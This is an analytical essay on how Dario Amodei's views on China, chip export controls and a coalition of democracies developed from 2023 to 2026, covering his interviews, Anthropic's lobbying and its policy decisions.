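Two months later Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked Amodei how anybody could regulate a technology that was part of the balance of power. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), Amodei replied that domestic regulation could work as it does for cars and aircraft, but that countries were in a race to the bottom with each other. He did not want anybody to build recklessly fast, particularly weapons, but he was also very worried about autocracies taking the lead. When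 Tangen asked how far behind they were, Amodei found it hard to say, but thought that the restrictions on chips and equipment might keep Russia and China two or three years behind if the American government made the right decisions.

In July 2023 Amodei wanted to keep chips from "bad actors". In April 2024 he worried about authoritarian countries holding the main resources, and by June he named Russia and China as the targets of the chip controls. The policy he supported hardly changed over those eleven months, but he became much more specific about whom it should target.

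He discussed the subject again with the economist Noah Smith and his co-host Erik Torenberg in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024), an episode of Econ 102 released on August 29, six weeks before the essay. The machine-made summary mixes up the speakers, so it is only a rough guide. Amodei seems to have supported keeping chip technology from autocracies to gain time for safety work, and to have feared that powerful AI might favour autocracies over democracies. He also seems to have discussed the tension between moving fast enough to outpace authoritarian governments and moving carefully. If so, this is his first known public suggestion that democracies might need to speed up, an idea missing from his testimony a year earlier.

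Part of the coalition claim therefore goes back to at least April 2024, when Amodei told Klein that democracies should lead together and hold most of the chips. He did not propose in those remarks to share the benefits with countries in return for their support. He also told Klein what adversaries might do with military AI, and the summary of the August interview mentions models that analyse intelligence and coordinate military logistics. But the essay contains the earliest known statement of both the idea that democracies should seek military superiority through AI and the final bargain with isolated adversaries. He may have raised these ideas earlier in a less noticed interview.

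### Possible reasons for a change

If Amodei changed his mind between August 2023 and October 2024, progress in China is an obvious possible reason. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the most capable Chinese AI company "for over a year", and that this had influenced how it expected things to develop. Anthropic must therefore have noticed DeepSeek by about January 2024, soon after DeepSeek released its first models and shortly before Amodei's interview with Klein.

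The timing fits, and Amodei says that DeepSeek influenced what he expected to happen, but he does not say that it made him want to keep China behind. When Tangen gave him a chance in June to say that Chinese models were catching up, he talked about chip controls instead. He had already asked senators in July 2023 to keep chips from bad actors, before DeepSeek had released anything. The DeepSeek model that alarmed Washington in January 2025 came too late to affect the essay, though it prompted him to write another one about export controls.

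He might also have come to expect powerful AI sooner. His forecasts from these months can be compared only roughly, because they are not all about the same thing.

| When he spoke | What he expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI that helps people cause large-scale destruction | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| April 2024 | AI that gives states a major military advantage | 2025 to 2028 |
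| June 2024 | A good chance of AI better than most people at most things | 2025 to 2027 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| February 2025 | The critical period for the balance of power | 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest |

The expected dates hardly changed, but 2026 was three years away when he testified and little more than one year away when he published the essay. Having less time left could well have made him feel a greater need to speak out. He told ChinaTalk that policy should aim at the critical period, but he did not say the approach of this period had changed his opinion.

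In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligent AI by about the end of the decade and wanted the American government to lead a project to build it before China did. He also proposed that democracies form an alliance, which would share the peaceful benefits with other countries if they gave up their own projects. This proposal is closer to Amodei's coalition and final bargain than anything Amodei is known to have said in public by then.

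According to the summary of the August interview, Amodei found Aschenbrenner's essay interesting but thought it leaned more towards nationalising AI companies than he did. Aschenbrenner's essay came too late to have inspired what Amodei told the Senate in 2023 or Klein in April 2024. It could have influenced the parts of the strategy that first appeared in October, but Amodei gives no sign of this, and his footnote refers to RAND.

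Amodei discusses the debate in Washington more openly than any other influence. Klein told him that members of Congress worried about foreign competition, and that if they didn't, national security officials would tell them America could not fall behind. Amodei agreed that both companies and countries could get caught in a bad dynamic. On ChinaTalk, he conceded the objection that regulation would let China jump ahead, which opponents of several AI bills had raised in the year before that interview.

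This mattered to him in the summer of 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Amodei at first thought the bill too strict, but by late August he thought the amended version did more good than harm. He had already told senators in July 2023 that controls would give America room to regulate, so he can't have got that argument from the 2024 debate, though the debate gave him a reason to repeat it more often.

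Amodei has not named any event in those months that changed his mind, and nothing he said in August 2023 contradicts the essay. His views may have been developing, or he may have become less cautious about stating them. Patel's interview slightly favours the first explanation. Patel's questions gave Amodei the chance to describe the contest as one between democracies and autocracies, and he probably would have done so if he had already seen it that way, but he did not.

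### "Not anything new"

When Schneider asked how he had come to support export controls, Amodei said he had felt "for a long time" that it was very important to keep the United States ahead of China. "This is not anything new", he said, adding that it was "just the first time I'm talking about it".

The second part of his statement is wrong. The essay had come out four months earlier, and before that he had talked to the Senate about America's lead, to Klein about democracies leading, and to Tangen about keeping China behind. The kindest interpretation is that he had never discussed the contest with China at length, since his answer to Tangen about Russia and China took less than half a minute.

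The statements that refute the second part also support the first, because they show that he had wanted to protect an American lead for at least nineteen months. No earlier public statement by him of this view is known.

In the same interview, Amodei also recalled that when Anthropic developed its responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, it was thinking a lot about competition between the United States and China and the need for better security. The policy's highest levels require a company to stop hostile states from stealing its models. This recollection is easier to check, and it matches what he said at the time. When Patel asked him about Chinese theft a month before the policy came out, Amodei said it was "one reason why we're focusing so hard on cybersecurity". So by August 2023 he was trying to keep at least Anthropic's own models from China.

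Amodei also told Schneider that his concern was about authoritarian government, not Chinese people, whom he would be glad to hire. He said he was no expert on China, but that many people thought it had had a chance to liberalise in the previous 10 or 15 years. If it had, he said, his view would be "completely different". His opinion of China may therefore have changed because he thought China had changed. But he did not say when he gave up hope of a freer China, and nothing in his known remarks from his time at OpenAI suggests he ever had that hope.

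### What would make cooperation possible

Schneider could think of only one encouraging precedent for cooperation with China, President Xi Jinping's decision to take climate change seriously, and he said even that was imperfect because solar panels have no military use. Amodei replied that China had kept some of its climate promises and not others, and that he expected roughly the same from an agreement on AI. He had seen similar behaviour from AI companies, which differ in how well they follow their voluntary safety policies.

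Amodei thought compelling evidence of danger might change this, but it would have to show a threat to the United States, China and every other country. He expected to learn a lot about the danger over the next 12 to 18 months.

Amodei had set a similar condition for American companies and the American military when he talked to Klein. He said no general would give up a huge advantage because of a vague future danger. But if researchers demonstrated "something truly scary" in 2025, such as a model that could help people make biological weapons, a "critical coalition" might agree to hold back. He thought a one-year stop in 2027 was probably feasible, but that a ten-year stop would be very hard because other countries would build the models and the economic pressure would be immense.

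A simple calculation shows why the evidence has to convince both governments. Suppose they agree to stop, and one of them considers cheating. Let W be the value to it of having powerful AI alone, D the damage from a catastrophe, and p the chance that building the AI causes one. If keeping the agreement is worth zero, cheating is worth

(1 − p)W − pD

Cheating is therefore worthwhile as long as p is below W/(W + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent would keep the agreement, but one that puts it at 2 percent would cheat, so the first would have little reason to sign, however frightened it was.

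The calculation also suggests that Amodei may be asking for too much. Governments that cared enough about survival would not need anything close to proof. With inspections, they would need even less evidence, because a government that expected to be caught would have less to gain from cheating. Amodei did not bring up inspections with Schneider.

His condition may also be hard to meet in time. A weak model that misbehaves in a laboratory may not frighten a superpower, and once a model is strong enough to frighten one, it may be too late to study it safely. Amodei told Klein he hoped people would learn "bloodlessly", from a danger demonstrated before it hurt anyone.

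He was willing to cooperate in smaller ways in the meantime. He thought conversations between researchers were the most promising channel, and he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out dangerous information. He did not consider the model dangerous yet, but he advised DeepSeek to take the problem seriously.

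### The interviews of 2026

Patel interviewed Amodei again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 and asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Amodei gave a much fuller answer than anything he had said there in 2023. He said that if AI favoured the attacker, each side could easily destroy the other, and that even if it didn't, it might be unclear whose AI would win a fight. He argued that nuclear deterrence is stable because both sides know what a war would do to them, but that two governments that each believed they had a 90 percent chance of winning would be much more likely to fight. He also feared that the world might split in two, with one half under a high-tech dictatorship that would be very hard to remove.

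This is a better argument for the danger claim than anything in the essay. But its first half is an argument against having two evenly matched powers, and it would apply to two democracies that distrusted each other. Only the fear of permanent dictatorship depends on what kind of government China has.

Amodei expected powerful AI to spread to everybody eventually. He wanted democracies to have the "stronger hand" when countries negotiated the rules. But he said democracies should not simply dictate those rules, because the other side is always catching up and because taking complete control would be wrong. He still preferred a coalition of democracies to the United States acting alone, but thought a coalition would require more international cooperation than governments seemed to want at the time.

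He also recognised a danger that the 2024 essay had left out. Patel suggested that one passage in Amodei's latest essay amounted to saying that the Chinese Communist Party could not be allowed to exist. Amodei said he had been exploring that view, not necessarily endorsing it. He said a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to take actions now that could cause instability. This is the security dilemma, although he applied it only to the most extreme policy. Chip controls and efforts to gain a stronger position could provoke a milder form of the same reaction.

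Patel objected that trade with China since the 1970s had made more than a billion people better off, and that isolation would not necessarily have made the country democratic, citing North Korea. He asked why AI should not be shared in the same spirit. Amodei answered that one possibility was for democracies to sell China the cures that AI discovers but not the chips and data centres. He expected AI to make economic growth easy and political freedom hard to achieve, so he was willing to give up some growth for freedom. His example of selling cures was less generous than what he had told Schneider a year earlier, which was that Chinese researchers could rent the model itself to look for them.

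*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that Amodei "reiterated his stances" on China and export controls. That is broadly right, but his tone had changed. In the essay he wanted "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", but on the podcast he talked mostly about leverage in a negotiation. The change had partly appeared in 2025, when he told Schneider that crushing adversaries was not the plan.

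In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He also thought the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Such a treaty would fit the condition he had set in 2025, since an engineered plague would threaten both countries and benefit neither, but it would be far narrower than an agreement to slow down because it would ban only one kind of misuse. By then, the year and a half in which he had expected to learn so much had just ended.

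Shultz, a hostile critic, thinks the founder of a technology company should not be making foreign policy. He asks what Amodei meant by "even", and complains that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not worry about losing control of AI. The complaint is fair with regard to the Chinese public and researchers. Labenz, for example, devoted part of his Cognitive Revolution series on China to the country's work on AI safety. The complaint is less effective against Amodei's 2025 argument, which was about what the Chinese government would agree to, though Amodei's evidence for that was also second-hand.

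### How reliable his memory is

People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who believed in 2019 that AI would matter for national security, and in 2025 that America must stay ahead of China, may sincerely remember holding the same view all along.

Amodei described a related problem when Patel asked what future historians of AI would find hardest to recover. He said that anything that happened "looks inevitable in retrospect", and that people may have made decisions in a great hurry that later seem carefully calculated. He imagined a situation in which somebody hands him half a page, he has two minutes to choose between A and B, and he chooses B because he has to eat lunch.

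Amodei also had reason to present his view as an old one. DeepSeek had just become a serious competitor when he spoke to ChinaTalk, so a new call for export controls would have looked self-interested. Schneider's question also implied that Amodei had abandoned his earlier fear of races. His reply, "This is not anything new," addressed both suspicions. However, the evidence that he held this view before his Senate testimony is mainly his own account.

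His later writing gives another reason why the public record may understate what he believed. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic and other safety advocates had made only modest requests, such as transparency laws and chip controls, because policymakers were so reluctant to act on AI. If he chose requests for their chances of success, he may have kept more ambitious ideas to himself. That would help to explain why the coalition and the final bargain appeared so late, although such explanations are easy to supply afterwards.

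No colleague appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed when Amodei formed his view. Jack Clark, one of his closest colleagues, showed in his September 2022 testimony that he wanted America to stay ahead. Amodei said the same in the Senate ten months later, and the two must have discussed it. The former colleagues who remember Amodei's fear of kidnapping and his anger over the plan to sell AGI do not say that he wanted to keep China behind.

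Amodei's private papers might show what he thought about China before he wrote the essay. He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown his early memo on scaling to only a few people and had written other documents "that I showed to almost no one". He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, kept the idea secret, and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty. If one of Amodei's documents from that time discusses China, it would be better evidence of his early views than anything he has said about them since.

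## Lobbying and company decisions on China

Anthropic's lobbying reports and contracts contain almost nothing about export controls before October 2024 and a great deal afterwards.

Anthropic registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter (Axios, 2023). *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (Oprysko, 2024) put its payments to two outside firms at $280,000 for the year. The company's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) for the first lobbyist on its own staff listed only "Artificial intelligence policy" under specific issues. Stoney Burke of Aquia Group, one of the outside firms, named the CREATE AI Act in the *Lobbying Report* (2024) he signed that July. The bill would set up a national computing resource for AI research, which is close to what Jack Clark had asked senators for in 2022. Anthropic's policy post from that spring, *Third-party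 testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), was about testing, Amodei's first priority in the Senate.

Apart from Amodei's supply chain recommendation to the Senate in 2023, Anthropic is not known to have asked for export controls in any filing, public comment or policy post before the essay. This is only weak evidence that the company didn't care about them, because lobbyists can discuss chips under the heading of AI policy and Anthropic's lobbying operation was small. It spent $220,000 in the third quarter of 2024, about half of what OpenAI spent, according to Axios (2024).

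Later filings are much more specific. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, lists export controls among the subjects on which Anthropic's own staff lobbied in the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.01 million. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) also lists them, and Anthropic later reported work on "Export Controls and Distillation". (Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.) Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, though it also lobbied on cybersecurity, safety standards and health care. As far as the filings show, the company began lobbying on export controls after Amodei had publicly argued for them.

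### The DeepSeek essay

On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". They called for both "proactive development efforts" and strong export controls, combining the speed and denial claims.

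Later that month DeepSeek's new model knocked about 17 percent off Nvidia's share price, and many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Besides arguing that cheaper training makes controls more important, he tried to show that DeepSeek's low costs were nothing unusual. The cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged DeepSeek's base model to be worse than the leading American ones by about a factor of two in training cost. A company matching that lower standard a year later should therefore have needed

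1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

of the original cost. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the figure was $40 million, the trend predicts $5 million, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million. What was new, he wrote, was that a Chinese company had got there first.

Amodei also argued that smuggling could supply a company of DeepSeek's size but not the much larger number of chips needed for powerful AI. Even with falling costs, he expected powerful AI to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and at that price a million chips would cost $20 billion. He thought a buyer could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion.

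This argument has held up only in part. Anthropic later wrote that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei thought could be hidden and much less than his $10 billion figure, and the alleged scheme was detected. But the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so the two companies did not need to smuggle any.

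Amodei thought the number of chips China obtained would determine whether it had powerful AI. If it got millions, both China and the United States would have the technology. China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, which together with its factories might give it a commanding lead in everything. If it did not get millions, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He wrote that this temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

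That last idea explains how the leader could pull further ahead without its rivals' agreement, whereas in "Machines of Loving Grace" the lead becomes permanent mainly because rivals agree to stop competing. But the leader does this by immediately using its AI to build more powerful AI, so a country that pauses for six months to make its systems safe loses six months of compounding progress. Amodei does not mention safety as a use for the lead in the DeepSeek essay, though he had done so in the Senate and would again on ChinaTalk within weeks.

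He added in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only "military dominance". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* critically summed up his offer as life under all-powerful AI that is American-owned instead of Chinese-owned.

### From the White House to Congress

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for tighter chip controls and better security at AI laboratories, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The company found it harder to decide what to say about the "diffusion rule", a cap on chip exports to roughly 150 countries that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In February, Amodei had said the substance of the rule was "less of an immediate concern" because it applied farther up the supply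 chain, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. By the end of April, Anthropic had stated in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "strongly supports" the rule and considered it essential to winning the competition with China.

The comment's best evidence came from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese laboratories threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute grows by a factor of 5/3 each year, or about 4.6 over three years. Epoch considered some of the underlying estimates uncertain, and the Chinese slowdown started before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot explain all of it.

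A cap on 150 countries fits poorly with a coalition that is supposed to attract new members by sharing. Anthropic also suggested agreements between governments for the biggest buyers, which is closer to the essay. But it wanted America to keep "control over the global distribution of AI infrastructure" and American firms to build that infrastructure at home. Its proposal resembles the entente strategy but leaves out most of the partners, perhaps because the company was writing to an administration that favored putting America first.

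The administration was not persuaded and let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, reasoning that this would crowd China out of the region. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that Ben Buchanan, an architect of the diffusion rule who was by then working for Anthropic, opposed the deal.

In December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, presented the company's case for tighter controls to the Senate. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) criticised the Biden administration too, for not acting decisively or quickly enough. He wanted to keep both Nvidia's H200 chips and its newer Blackwell chips from China, and to get allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, including parts and servicing. He also proposed voluntary safety standards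 to be shared with allies, and restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of both chips and frontier models. But ten months earlier Amodei had told ChinaTalk that rented chips worried him less than exported ones, and that a Chinese laboratory could safely rent a model to look for cancer drugs.

Trump instead allowed limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison makes his alarm clear, but it describes chips poorly, because they can be used to design drugs as well as weapons. His 2024 comparison with Atoms for Peace had allowed for both uses.

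According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*, Amodei then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in February and, privately, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban certain chip sales. The House version had already passed a committee, so Amodei did not start the push for a ban. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, took the other side, arguing that China would develop its own chips more slowly if it depended on American ones.

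By September 2026 three such bills were attached to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. One would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips, another would make companies track their chips, and the third would press allies to restrict equipment. When the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked lawmakers to remove all three, Anthropic resigned from it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The council's remaining members included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia.

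### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is the fullest statement of the company's position. In its first scenario, Washington tightens the controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, Chinese companies have few customers beyond a small group of autocracies, and the United States has the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese army and economy adopt them faster than their American counterparts do, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

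The paper offers good evidence that chips are China's weak point. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the paper's two scenarios differ only in whether Washington takes Anthropic's advice. The paper includes no scenario in which China catches up despite tight controls or retaliates against them, and none in which an American company with a two-year lead loses control of its own model.

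Anthropic keeps a version of the lead-time argument, warning that a close race would discourage safety checks and regulation. But its only three recommendations are to close the loopholes in the chip controls, fight distillation and sell American AI abroad, none of which would make an American company slow down. In 2023 Amodei wanted "breathing room" so that America could impose standards on its own companies, but in the 2028 paper its purpose is to let democracies set the world's rules.

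The company also rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won. Thirteen months earlier, it had told the Commerce Department that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", which seems to imply such a finish line.

Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported Chhabra's estimate that July that the US lead was six to nine months, which was below the hoped-for range. Chhabra thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. In Amodei's own example, six months of the lead are spent on safety, which would leave a margin of zero to three months. If Chhabra was right, distillation had also halved the US lead, and chip controls do little to prevent it directly. Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week.

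### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already barred users in China, but Chinese companies could get around this through foreign subsidiaries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any company, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another restricted country. Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

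Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) repeats an executive's statement to the Financial Times that the block would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In August 2025, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion. If the executive meant a yearly loss of $100 million to $300 million, the company gave up roughly 2 to 6 percent of its sales. That was a real sacrifice for a firm that was losing money, but it did not threaten the firm's survival.

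The reasons Anthropic gave for the ban were partly commercial. They included the risk that the banned customers would distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and allied countries. Chhabra told senators that the ban put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest", which leaves open whether it would also hurt profit in the longer term.

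The ban is also hard to reconcile with the promise of benefits for all. A Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore could no longer use Claude to look for a cure. Chhabra said Anthropic regretted this and considered well-meaning Chinese users further victims of their government's system. In the essay's terms, the company was withholding the carrot until a final bargain that nobody had offered China.

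### Defence work and its limits

Working for the American military and intelligence agencies is the easiest part of the strategy to combine with making money. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that its Claude Gov models were in use across the intelligence community, and Legis1 reports that Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department is worth $200 million. These deals fit the strategy's claim about military superiority, but a company that didn't share that view might have wanted them too.

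In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Within days Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm close to the Trump administration, according to Ben's Bites' *Filing*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In June the president directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

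The two refusals limit the military claim in different ways. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable for them, but he allowed that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, so this objection is about timing. He objects to surveillance on principle, because the danger he sees in a Chinese "country of geniuses" is largely what a government could do with it to its own people. An executive who cared only about beating China, or only about government contracts, would have had little reason to fight over either point.

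### The charge of commercial motive

Nvidia's spokesman accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote in 2026 that Amodei was making a case to concentrate economic power in Anthropic. Global Times collected similar views from Chinese experts, including Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei. Liu argued that if an AI company persuades a government that its technology will decide the fate of nations, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and fewer competitors.

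Nvidia wants to sell chips and the Chinese government wants to buy them, but their case that export controls serve Anthropic's commercial interests is stronger than those motives suggest. Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download and run cheaply, while Anthropic charges for access to its proprietary models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that the Chinese models challenge Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers. Export controls that weaken or delay these models protect Anthropic's prices. The controls may also make chips easier for Anthropic to get. One bill it lobbied on, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before exporting to countries such as China. Anthropic's lobbying on export controls became visible only after Chinese models had become serious competition.

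Even the ban on Chinese-owned customers could be good business. If it cost $250 million a year when revenue was $5 billion, it would pay for itself by preventing a loss of

250 / 5,000 = 5 percent

of revenue to cheaper Chinese models. That is a low bar, and it falls as the company grows.

Anthropic replies that Amodei has never claimed that only his company can build safe AI, and that he has called for transparency rules that would also apply to Anthropic. This answers Huang's caricature but barely addresses the argument about prices.

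A better defence is that OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese models, so they also benefit from any slowdown in China. Chhabra said Chinese laboratories were distilling OpenAI's and Google's models too, so a laboratory cut off from Claude could switch to one of those. Anthropic therefore paid the whole cost of its ban and received only part of the benefit. Yet when Chhabra testified three months later, he said no other frontier company had done the same. OpenAI and Google were still members of the trade association when it fought the chip bills. Google's interests are different because it sells its own chips and cloud services around the world, but OpenAI's are very similar to Anthropic's. If commercial interest were enough to produce Anthropic's policy, OpenAI should have had a similar one.

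Amodei also entered disputes that a purely commercial executive would have avoided. Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips, and he opposed the White House on chip sales even though it could hurt the company in many ways, as it did when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's own models. Supporting the chip bills would be weak evidence of his sincerity on its own, because they help Anthropic whatever he believes, but his willingness to quarrel with a supplier and the government over them is stronger evidence.

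Anthropic's clearest conflict between profit and principle was over money from the Persian Gulf, and it chose profit. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, the company ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi bought the largest block. In a leaked message from July 2025, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money, and that it is hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person may profit from it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September, two days before it banned Chinese-owned customers.

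Amodei distinguished between taking an autocrat's money and giving an autocrat chips, and he still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf. The distinction is sound, since a shareholder without control does not possess powerful AI. But in 2024, a year earlier, when the company needed less capital, it had refused Saudi money on security grounds. That refusal is also the only known decision from before the essay in which Anthropic turned down an authoritarian government when doing so might have hurt the company. It came a few weeks before Amodei's interview with Ezra Klein and had nothing to do with China.

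## What his essays of 2026 kept and what they changed

Amodei gave the entente strategy three paragraphs in 2024 and called it a guess. He returned to it in four essays in 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. He became stricter about chips, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

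### January: who might abuse powerful AI

In 2024 Amodei had barely argued that powerful AI in authoritarian hands would be a disaster, but in January 2026 he argued it at length. He wrote that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but an autocrat with powerful AI would not depend on them. He described four tools such a ruler might use: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from what he called a "virtual Bismarck".

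He also answered two objections. The first was that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. Amodei was not sure they would, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. The second was that countries could defend themselves against drones and cyberattacks. He replied that they would need comparable AI to do so, which makes their defence depend on the balance of power in AI.

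Amodei then ranked those he feared, in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party came first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI came second. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres, which their governments could seize, came third. AI companies came fourth. He admitted this was awkward to write as the head of an AI company, but thought such a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash customers.

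The second entry on the list matters most for the entente strategy, because in 2024 Amodei had proposed giving democracies military superiority without discussing how they might abuse it. He now wanted them to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He therefore ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons, but with great caution, because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic defended similar limits against the Pentagon that year.

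None of this softened his position on China. He opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Party, and called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single action available. A coalition that achieved "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit how they used AI against their own people. He also wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In 2024 he had imagined dissidents using AI against their rulers. Having foreign intelligence services do so is more aggressive, and Chinese leaders could reasonably read it as a plan to overthrow them.

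Amodei said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. He also thought that democracies could not stop or greatly slow their own AI development, because autocracies would continue theirs. But he argued that denying autocracies chips would give democracies a lead, and that they could use part of it to build AI more carefully. He had made this lead-time argument to the Senate and to ChinaTalk, but had left it out of the 2024 passage on the entente.

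In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the January essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. He is right about China. The essay also added a warning about democracies, which is easily compatible with Amodei's position on China.

### June: binding rules and conditions for members

In January Amodei still wanted governments to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules once the evidence was stronger. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* pointed out that this did not fit his own timetable. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, but California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly mild transparency law.

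By June Amodei was no longer willing to wait, because he thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming implications for cybersecurity, had put the risks beyond doubt. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each large model for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

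He presented these rules as the next step after transparency, which he said had been the right approach while the dangers were still vague. That account leaves out his Senate testimony, in which he had asked for compulsory testing before release, so the June proposal was partly a return to an old request. He said he had asked for less in between because early rules might have targeted the wrong risks and few policymakers were willing to act.

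The June essay also contains his fullest description of the coalition. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and keep both from adversaries. They would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules, and approve new medicines faster by harmonising their procedures. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

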